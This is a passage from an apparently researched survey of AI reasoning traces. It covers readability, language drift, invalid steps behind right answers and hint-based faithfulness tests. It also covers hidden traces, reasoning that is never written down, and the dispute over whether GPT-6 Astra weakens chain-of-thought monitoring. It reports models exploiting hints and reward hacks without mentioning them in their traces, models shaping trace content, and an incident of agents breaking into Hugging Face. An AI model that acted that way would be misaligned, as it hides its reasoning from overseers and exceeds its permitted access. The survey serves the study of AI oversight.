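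The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice differs from the one in the proof, but it doesn't encourage the translator to expose errors either. The translator writes four versions of each solution. If the solver's answer is wrong, a version that scores above average with the verifier loses up to about 1.7 points, depending on its score. A version that scores below average loses 2, so the least convincing versions receive the largest penalty. Rewriting might still help a reader by removing clutter around a mistake, but it could also remove contradictions that would have made the reader suspicious.

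### How people rate DeepSeek-R1's traces

The case for separating the two tasks also draws on *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), in which Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning about questions such as which employer a man worked for while also employed by a certain university. One group of 25 saw raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, a widely used reasoning model. Another saw summaries of those traces, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in under 100 words, and a third saw explanations that the same model wrote afterwards. The last group saw short traces, produced by a fixed procedure, that named the type of time relation and quoted the relevant fact.

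Each participant rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5. The median ratings below come from the team's longer paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025).

| Reasoning shown | Could follow each step | Helped explain the conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1 trace | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
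| Short trace from a fixed procedure | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Before collecting these ratings, the team trained four smaller models on each of the four kinds of text. Three of the models answered most accurately after training on the raw R1 traces, which people later rated lowest. Training on the short traces, which people rated highest, produced the least accurate models. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the traces they use for training.

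The ratings measure how clear the reasoning seemed, not whether it helped anyone catch a mistake. A summary can be pleasant to read and still omit the step where the trace went wrong. The questions also required finding only one fact in a short passage, so a long trace was mostly a burden. Readers might value the detail more on a problem that needs many steps.

### How often traces become unreadable

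R1's traces tire readers mainly because they are long and wandering. Some other traces contain passages that hardly anyone could follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an excerpt that the independent evaluator METR found in GPT-5's reasoning, which includes fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

*The unintelligibility is ours*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from OpenAI's system card for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The evaluator Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences, and were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

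*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found far fewer problems. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from 0 to 4 for whether a user could follow them. Average scores, as a share of the maximum, ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the team garbled traces, for instance by replacing words with random ones, scores fell to between 0 and 50%, so the grader could at least detect obvious nonsense.

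These scores are high partly because the team graded only traces that led to right answers and did not deduct points for length or abandoned approaches. A trace that exhausted Bhambri and colleagues' participants could therefore have scored full marks. The sample also left out o3 and GPT-5, which produced the strangest published examples, because OpenAI does not release their raw traces.

A trace can also be written in clear sentences but leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested for this by giving two small language models longer and longer opening portions of a trace, asking them to finish the problem from each one, and averaging their accuracy over all the portions. If a trace lays out its reasoning fully, a small model should be able to solve the problem from a portion that stops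 well before the end.

Across about 84,000 traces from 12 open models, traces from the more accurate models tended to help the small models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for how much its traces helped. Emmons and colleagues had given the same model 99.7% for readability and 96.7% for including all the necessary reasoning. One possible explanation is that a strong grader fills in missing steps without noticing they are missing.

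However, an accurate model can also write traces that help a weaker reader. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the four most accurate models and ranked first for helping small models, although its traces were among the longest and most repetitive. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh. Shortening a trace saves reading time but may remove steps the reader needs to follow it.

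All these measurements use models in place of human readers, so they can also overstate how well people could follow a trace. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes a compressed notation of abbreviations and symbols that people struggle to read, but that models still seem able to use to answer questions and recover details. A person may therefore be unable to use a trace that a small model can. Kirchner and colleagues did find that training traces to be clear to a small model made them clearer to people, but this surprised them, and they had tested it only on school mathematics.

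### Why the wording drifts

When a model learns by imitating worked examples, training penalises it for departing from their wording. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the steps can change in any way that doesn't make the answer worse. Sullivan and Koller turn this idea into a proof. For a question $x$, a trace $z$ and an answer $y$, they compare the model's probabilities, $\pi$, with those of human writing, $P$, and define language drift as

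$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z, y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z, y \mid x)\big) \right].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and is large when the model almost never writes things that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation training keeps drift below a fixed limit, whereas reinforcement learning on answers alone does not. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can achieve, and conclude that developers cannot keep traces readable without losing performance at the frontier.

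That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the definition counts changes in the answers as well as in the wording. If people solve a type of problem 70% of the time, a model that writes the same steps but gives the right answer 99% of the time has a drift of about 0.78. At 99.99% the drift is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a mistaken human trace now leads to a right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But a model could also improve by more often writing what people write when they solve the problem correctly. This would count as drift, although the traces would be perfectly readable.

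The practical evidence is more modest. DeepSeek found that the traces from its experimental model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. Penalising language switching made them more readable but reduced performance. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, reinforcement learning led to more drift than imitation when the task required behaviour that the original model could not produce. Separate training runs on the same data also drifted in different ways, so knowing one model's habits may not help a reader follow another's.

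Drift can affect the answer as well as the trace. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users of Anthropic's models have nicknamed "Claudish": "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, only owners can merge.

Contributors to the LessWrong debate disagree about whether unreadable reasoning is the normal result of such training or is peculiar to OpenAI's models. Some say that other companies' models, including several more capable than o3, write fairly ordinary English. Others reply that those companies may have trained the traces to be readable, in which case readable traces would be weak evidence of what rewarding answers does by itself. One contributor adds that o3's repeated filler words came mostly from later safety training, while the earlier training had gradually changed what words meant. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing how each company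 trained its models.

### Rewarding traces that other models can follow

Developers can also reward a model for writing clear traces. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They cut each trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and asked three other models, the listeners, to continue from each point. The model that wrote the trace earned a point each time a listener reached the same answer it had, up to nine points per trace. A separate stage of training then improved the final answers without directly training the wording of the trace.

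On a set of logic puzzles, the reward for being easy to follow lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 32.6% to 28.9%. Adding the training on answers raised it to 35.7%, but training only for right answers reached 38.3%, so some of the legibility tax remained. The traces became shorter and more direct, and scored better on a legibility measure the team took from Emmons and colleagues.

The listeners' reward depends on agreement, not correctness. If a trace leads all three to the same wrong answer every time, it earns the full nine points. The method can therefore teach a model to present mistakes clearly and persuasively. Unlike the prover-verifier game, it does not train a checker to recognise them.

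## Whether the steps are valid, and whether they produced the answer

A reasoning trace can fail in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. Its argument is invalid if a step does not follow from the question and the earlier steps, even when the final answer is right. The trace can also be an inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer, if something other than the written steps produced that answer.

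*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a right answer after a wrong step. In an artificial word problem about desert animals, a model had to work out how many cells each cheetah has. The only organ the problem lists for a cheetah is the mitral valve, so the model should have multiplied the number of mitral valves by the number of cells in each. Instead, it multiplied by the number of cells in a pericardium, a different organ. The final answer was still right because the number of mitral valves was zero, so the product was zero either way.

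A model can also write a sound argument for an answer it reached another way. For example, it might copy the factors of 8,051 from a web page and then derive them from 90² − 7². Li, Yang and colleagues found signs of something similar in open models (*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, 2026). At each step of a trace, they estimated from the model's internal state how strongly it already favoured the right answer. On one planning problem, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had settled on its answer by the first step but kept writing reasoning.

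### Right answers with invalid steps

Programs cannot reliably check ordinary traces, so Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The program that writes each problem also records which quantities every step needs, and a second program can use this record to check a model's trace. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so 21 + 18 equals 16.

The checker accepts a trace only if the model defines every quantity before using it, computes it from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity the question asks for. Suppose a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a step requires the number of glands per manatee but the model uses the number of manatees, the trace fails the check, even though the result is the same.

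The team trained a model about the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems that required up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training.

| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
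| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At the hardest level, 750 of the 2,376 right answers came with invalid traces. The checker could not parse 352 of these, though a person might have been able to follow some. Another 384 would have looked fine to someone who checked only the form and the arithmetic. In nearly all of those, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer was still right, usually because the right quantity would have given the same value (234 traces) or the model later multiplied by zero (119). A reader could find such errors only by comparing the trace with the question, as with the subtler mistakes of the sneaky prover in OpenAI's experiment.

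Lucky coincidences are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, since every quantity is one of only 23 numbers and about 15% of the answers are zero. This makes the 31.6% figure a poor guide to how often a large model reaches a right answer by wrong steps. Puduppully and colleagues say their models are too small and artificial for direct conclusions about frontier systems. They add that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they did not test whether the traces were faithful. Their result still shows that training only on valid traces doesn't guarantee valid traces on harder problems. Doubling the length of training made little difference.

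Checking the steps would still have helped on these problems. At the hardest level, the model was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was not. But the checker already had information on which quantities each step needed, and a reader would have to work that out.

### Scoring each step

A program that checks only final answers would give full marks to all 750 of those solutions. To avoid this, researchers have tried scoring the steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had people mark errors in solutions to grade-school problems. Puduppully and colleagues recount that feedback on final answers led to about the same number of wrong answers as feedback on steps, but to more right answers with wrong steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made a similar comparison on harder competition problems and found that a scorer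 trained on human judgements of each step picked out right solutions better than one trained on final answers.

Such a scorer, or process reward model, usually judges step $s_i$ from the question $Q$ and the steps up to that point:

$$\hat{y}_i = f(Q, s_1, \ldots, s_i),$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is its verdict on the step. Because human labels are expensive, some developers estimate them. They have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out that process reward models therefore measure whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. If a model usually notices that it should not have added 23 and 20 in the cafeteria problem and starts again, the mistaken addition gets a high score.

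Raw traces include approaches that the model tries and then drops. A scorer that sees only the steps so far may count a dropped approach as the first error. To avoid this, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a scorer that also reads the later steps. In the paper's analysis, this cut the share of cases in which the scorer misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%.

### How well step-checkers do now

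In ProcessBench, a widely used test, a checker must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions, so it is low if either is low. Zhang and colleagues' larger model, with 14 billion parameters, scores 75.8 out of 100. In the same comparison, o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scores 87.9.

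Checkers score lower on harder solutions. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. A specialised scorer with 72 billion parameters scored 37.3 on these solutions, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right steps and on wrong steps) of 86.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Its balanced accuracy in finding the first error was 70.6%.

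A mostly valid solution may still be of little use. According to the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge 888 university-level mathematics proofs written by other models. Experts had already marked the errors, so the test could also show whether a model rejected a proof for the right reason.

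| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

If half of a set of such proofs were valid, about 75% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that an earlier checker had been unsure about, so these figures probably understate how well the models judge ordinary proofs. The test also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

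Telling a checker to be stricter can make it less accurate. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared three prompts on olympiad proofs that people had graded. The prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. The team suggests that a model checking one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap. Smaller models more often accepted flawed proofs, sometimes supplying a missing argument themselves without reporting that it was missing.

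Combining several verdicts worked better. Naik and colleagues had small models judge each proof 12 times, mostly with differently worded prompts, and accepted it if at least 8 verdicts were favourable. This brought some of the small models close to the frontier ones. For research-level mathematics, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that treats each step as doubtful until it has traced the facts behind it. It rejected every invalid proof in its test, but it also failed to verify three valid ones because the underlying model lacked information about conventions that specialists leave unstated.

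### The hint test

Even a perfect check of each step's validity would not show whether the steps produced the answer. To study that, researchers change something the model reads and observe the effect. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they counted the trace as faithful only if the model acknowledged the hint in it.

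Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. Reinforcement learning on final answers improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When this training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned it in their traces less than 2% of the time.

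Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the rate depended strongly on the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
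| Tags in the question gave this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The grading program expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, rarely changed a model's choice. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

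DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' test, but Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the standard for acknowledging a hint was broader. The standard can greatly affect the rate. The rates above come from a judge model that assessed whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain keywords, and sent only unclear cases to judges. For the professor hint, this raised the rate from 53.9% to 97.3%. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often traces are faithful in general.

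Readers who see only the answer are much less likely to find out about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took small models' traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%, so those traces had contributed to the answer. They also found that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. A model told that a professor favours option B might list the evidence for B and omit the evidence against it. The steps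 would then have helped produce the answer, but a reader would not know why the model had chosen them.

Another of their arguments is weaker because it relies on sampling many traces per question, and a reader normally sees only one. They calculated the chance that at least one of the sampled traces would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, it was close to 90% with 16 traces. But it would be about 81% ($1 - 0.9^{16}$) even if only one trace in ten mentioned the hint. For hints hidden in tags or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

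### Altering and deleting steps

Researchers can also change the trace. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt a step, the model probably did not depend on that step. According to Young, they found that the models' dependence on their traces varied considerably from task to task.

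Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that such tests often end up measuring whether a model copies the stated answer. Many use solutions that end with an explicit answer. For the cafeteria problem, one might read "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." If a researcher corrupts the end of the solution, a model may go wrong simply because it copies the last line.

To test whether the steps produced the answer, Garcia gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 300 worked solutions to grade-school problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. In another experiment, Garcia left the working intact but put a wrong answer at the end, and the accuracy of models with about 7 billion parameters fell to nearly zero.

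The effect shrinks in larger models. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong final line 30% of the time, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. Garcia's main experiments also tested how models read finished solutions, not how they write their own. The experiments are a good reason to distrust studies that ignore where the answer appears, but they don't show that the intermediate steps have no effect on the answer when a model is writing them.

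Li and colleagues studied that stage directly. They counted a model as committed once its internal state gave the right answer a probability above 30%, and checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the internal state and the trace agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model had already committed to an answer but continued to write steps that barely changed the probability. Replacing the text of those steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

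The 30% threshold is low, since an undecided model would pass it on a two-option question. However, the team reports similar results for thresholds up to 50%. Garcia's own measurements during writing showed early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases. The two studies used different problems and measures, so neither figure is a general rate.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can see these influences by reading a trace. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later target sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

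The researchers then showed 80 people with university degrees the trace and four earlier sentences, and asked which one had influenced the target. The participants answered 50 such questions and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Nobody scored above 48%. Technical training, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the majority was right 42% of the time according to the abstract and 40% according to the results section.

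In one of the test's questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model moved on to planning the calculation instead. A reader might choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the model could still read the length in the problem if that sentence was removed.

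The deletion test therefore detects what affects the wording of the next sentence, which may not be what supports its content. It also misses a fact that the trace states twice, because deleting either statement leaves the other. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot tell from reading a model's text how the model produced it. It did not test whether they can check the mathematics, so someone who checked every sum correctly could still have scored 25%.

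### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thinking. They accept that writing this text makes models more accurate, but they object to the assumption that it leads to the answer in a way that a person can follow and use to judge the answer. Training on answers alone does not ensure that it does.

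Much of their evidence comes from models they trained to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether a model's own trace was a valid run of A*. Valid traces and correct paths were only loosely correlated, especially on unfamiliar mazes. Models trained on traces from unrelated mazes sometimes did as well as or better than models trained on the correct traces. A model trained on complicated mazes also wrote extremely long traces for grids with no walls, which suggests that trace length is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

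They suggest from such results that the text may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a person. The later iGSM study, which Kambhampati co-authored, complicates this. On problems within the training range, models trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82% correctly, but a model trained to write no trace answered 88% correctly, so the unrelated traces gave no visible benefit. On problems with 15 operations, models trained on unrelated traces answered 20% correctly, and those trained on proper traces answered 99% correctly. The content of a trace appears to matter once a problem is too long to solve without writing anything down.

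However, traces can have useful content without being readable throughout. In the same study, the team scrambled the opening of each training trace, about a fifth of the text. The resulting model was as accurate as the one trained on clean traces, although none of its own traces passed the checker.

The main reply to Kambhampati and colleagues is that even an incomplete trace can be useful evidence. According to Young, Baker and colleagues distinguish a trace that mirrors a model's internal computation from one that merely correlates with what the model does. Correlation may be enough to monitor the model. The iGSM results show such a correlation with answers, since a valid trace raised the chance of a right answer even though many right answers had invalid traces. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable, but think this may be accidental and could fade as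 developers train more heavily on answers alone.

One recommendation is that users verify the solution itself. In a proof, the written steps are the solution, so users would check those steps. The recommendation is little help with a forecast or a contested diagnosis, which users cannot check directly.

### What matters if you only want the right answer

A reader who can check the whole argument does not need to know how the model found the answer, as with the factorisation of 8,051, or which sentences influenced which others. Levy and colleagues' participants found it hard to identify those influences.

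A wrong answer whose steps look valid is more dangerous than a right answer with an invalid step, which may waste the reader's time or lead them to reject the answer. On the hardest iGSM problems, checking only the arithmetic would have missed many errors, so it makes sense for a reader with limited time to check first whether each step uses the right facts from the question. An AI checker's approval is useful but not decisive, since even the better checkers in Kong and colleagues' test accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs.

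Faithfulness matters more to a reader who uses the model for a second opinion. Suppose a physician mentions a suspected diagnosis, and the model adopts it and writes a plausible case for it without referring to the suggestion. The physician may take this as independent support, although the model only repeated the physician's guess. In Young's test, the two influences models acknowledged least often were an expert's opinion and the model's own supposed earlier answer. Asking the question in a new conversation, without mentioning a preferred answer, removes both.

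## Reasoning that is withheld or never written down

A trace can show what influenced an answer only if the model writes one and the developer lets users see it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show users their models' raw traces. Some models can also solve fairly hard problems without writing out any steps.

### Why companies hide traces

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it gave several reasons for hiding the raw trace from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor the trace for signs of misbehaviour, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, so it had not trained the trace to suit readers. It did not want to show users a trace without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and gave users a model-written summary instead.

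The competitive concern is partly about distillation, which is training a model on another model's output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, also presents distillation as a safety problem and argues that protecting exact reasoning traces matters for cybersecurity.

Google has some evidence that training can make a trace less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which Google trained on the trace. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the trace visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But OpenAI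 has said that it accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear reduction in how well it could monitor them.

Google's result is a reason not to grade traces, but a company could still publish traces without grading them. Publishing them would probably create pressure to tidy up traces that users found confusing or offensive, and it would make distillation easier.

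DeepSeek and Kimi accept those risks and return the raw trace through their own services. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, can also read everything it generates, although OpenAI hides the traces of its commercial models.

### What a summary can leave out

Suppose a user asks a model for a tax deadline. In its trace, the model finds two rules, cannot determine which one applies, and picks the more common one. The user might see only a summary, such as "identified the relevant rule and calculated the date." That would be roughly true, but it would omit the uncertainty about which rule applies, which is what the user needs to check.

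A summary can also omit something that influenced the answer. In Young's version of the hint test, models mentioned the hint in most of their traces but in fewer than a third of their answers. Summaries could mention it at any rate between those two, depending on which details the summarising model keeps.

A summary of a model's reasoning can still be useful for checking if it includes the steps. For example, if it lists the divisions that lead to a greatest common divisor, a reader can check each one, whichever model wrote the summary. When a summary contains only a statement that the model considered several approaches and verified the result, the reader has nothing to check, and it makes more sense to ask the model for a written solution than for a longer account of its thinking.

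### Solving problems without written steps

Researchers measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing intermediate results by testing how hard a problem it can solve with no reasoning trace.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such a test with mathematics problems, measuring their difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates.

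OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what changes monitorability, which is how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Since monitorability is hard to measure directly, the researchers instead measured how well a model reasons without a trace and how far it can control what its trace contains.

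They found that models reason better without a trace when their base model, the version that exists before later training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8. If it is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

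The link may exist because a lot of human text states results without showing the working. To predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to do the sum before writing it. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, directly lowers perplexity, so better reasoning without a trace may be a side effect of building a better model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and calls on all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

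Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect in OpenAI's study. The looped transformer, which repeats some of its stages before it produces each token, could plausibly do this. The repetition lets the model perform more operations, each building on the last, before it needs to write anything down.

Missing reasoning matters most for answers that a reader cannot check directly, such as a forecast or a diagnosis. If the model did not write down how it weighed the evidence, even the developer cannot read which facts it relied on. A justification the model writes afterwards may not mention those facts.

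These tests measure what a model can do when it has to answer without a trace, not how often it skips the trace in normal use. Harder problems may still require written steps. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so a higher effort setting may produce a more informative trace. A user who sees only a summary may benefit little from this.

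### How far models can control their traces

If a model can write whatever kind of trace a user asks for, a tidy trace is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. In March 2026, most of the models OpenAI tested were poor at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to reason entirely in lower-case letters or to add a particular word to every sentence.

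Across 13 models, the share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Many models wrote in their traces that they were failing to follow it, then continued to fail. Telling the models that someone was monitoring the trace raised the share only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

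OpenAI's November study found, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace. Training on text written by other models can also increase it. The November finding is compatible with the March result, which came from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, where nothing rewarded it for following instructions about its trace. Commercial models are trained on many more kinds of task, and some of that training may teach them to follow instructions wherever they apply.

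The low scores in March were not universal either. Cheng wrote in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody had known this because the model came out before the test existed.

Following an instruction about lower-case letters is very different from leaving out an important reason without being asked. OpenAI describes its tasks as practical stand-ins that could overestimate or underestimate the control that matters. A trace can be incomplete even when a model scores low on these tasks, since the models Young tested often failed to acknowledge a hint though nobody had told them to omit it.

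### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These concerns became public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The day before, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, had responded in *Red Alert* to a report in The Information that OpenAI was using a new technique that made models reveal less of their thinking. He warned that the technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible. According to draganover, The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer.

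Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, called the lack of insight into the model's reasoning "an even bigger deal" than the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some researchers feared that models would come to do their thinking in hidden layers, where nobody could read it. OpenAI disputed The Information's report and said that Astra did not reason this way. It agreed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said that this was not intentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor.

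*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Pachocki helped write, warned that readable traces are an opportunity for safety that might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the paper also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and that the EU's code of practice has developers file these reports with the EU's AI Office.

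The two sides agree that Astra writes down less of its reasoning, and disagree mainly about why. OpenAI's November study makes the company's explanation more plausible, because it found that better pretraining alone can improve the reasoning a model does without writing it down. But it found that changes to a model's architecture can do the same, so it does not rule out the critics' explanation. The cause makes no difference to someone checking one of Astra's answers. They cannot tell from the length of a short trace alone whether the problem was easy for the model or the model left most of its reasoning unwritten.

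### Training traces to be more informative

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers can reverse some of this weakening with an extra stage of training.

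Their method rewards a trace for making the model's output easier to predict. For each question, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output (its answer, with any explanation). The program then calculates $p_{ik}$, the probability that the model would have written output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward for trace $i$ is

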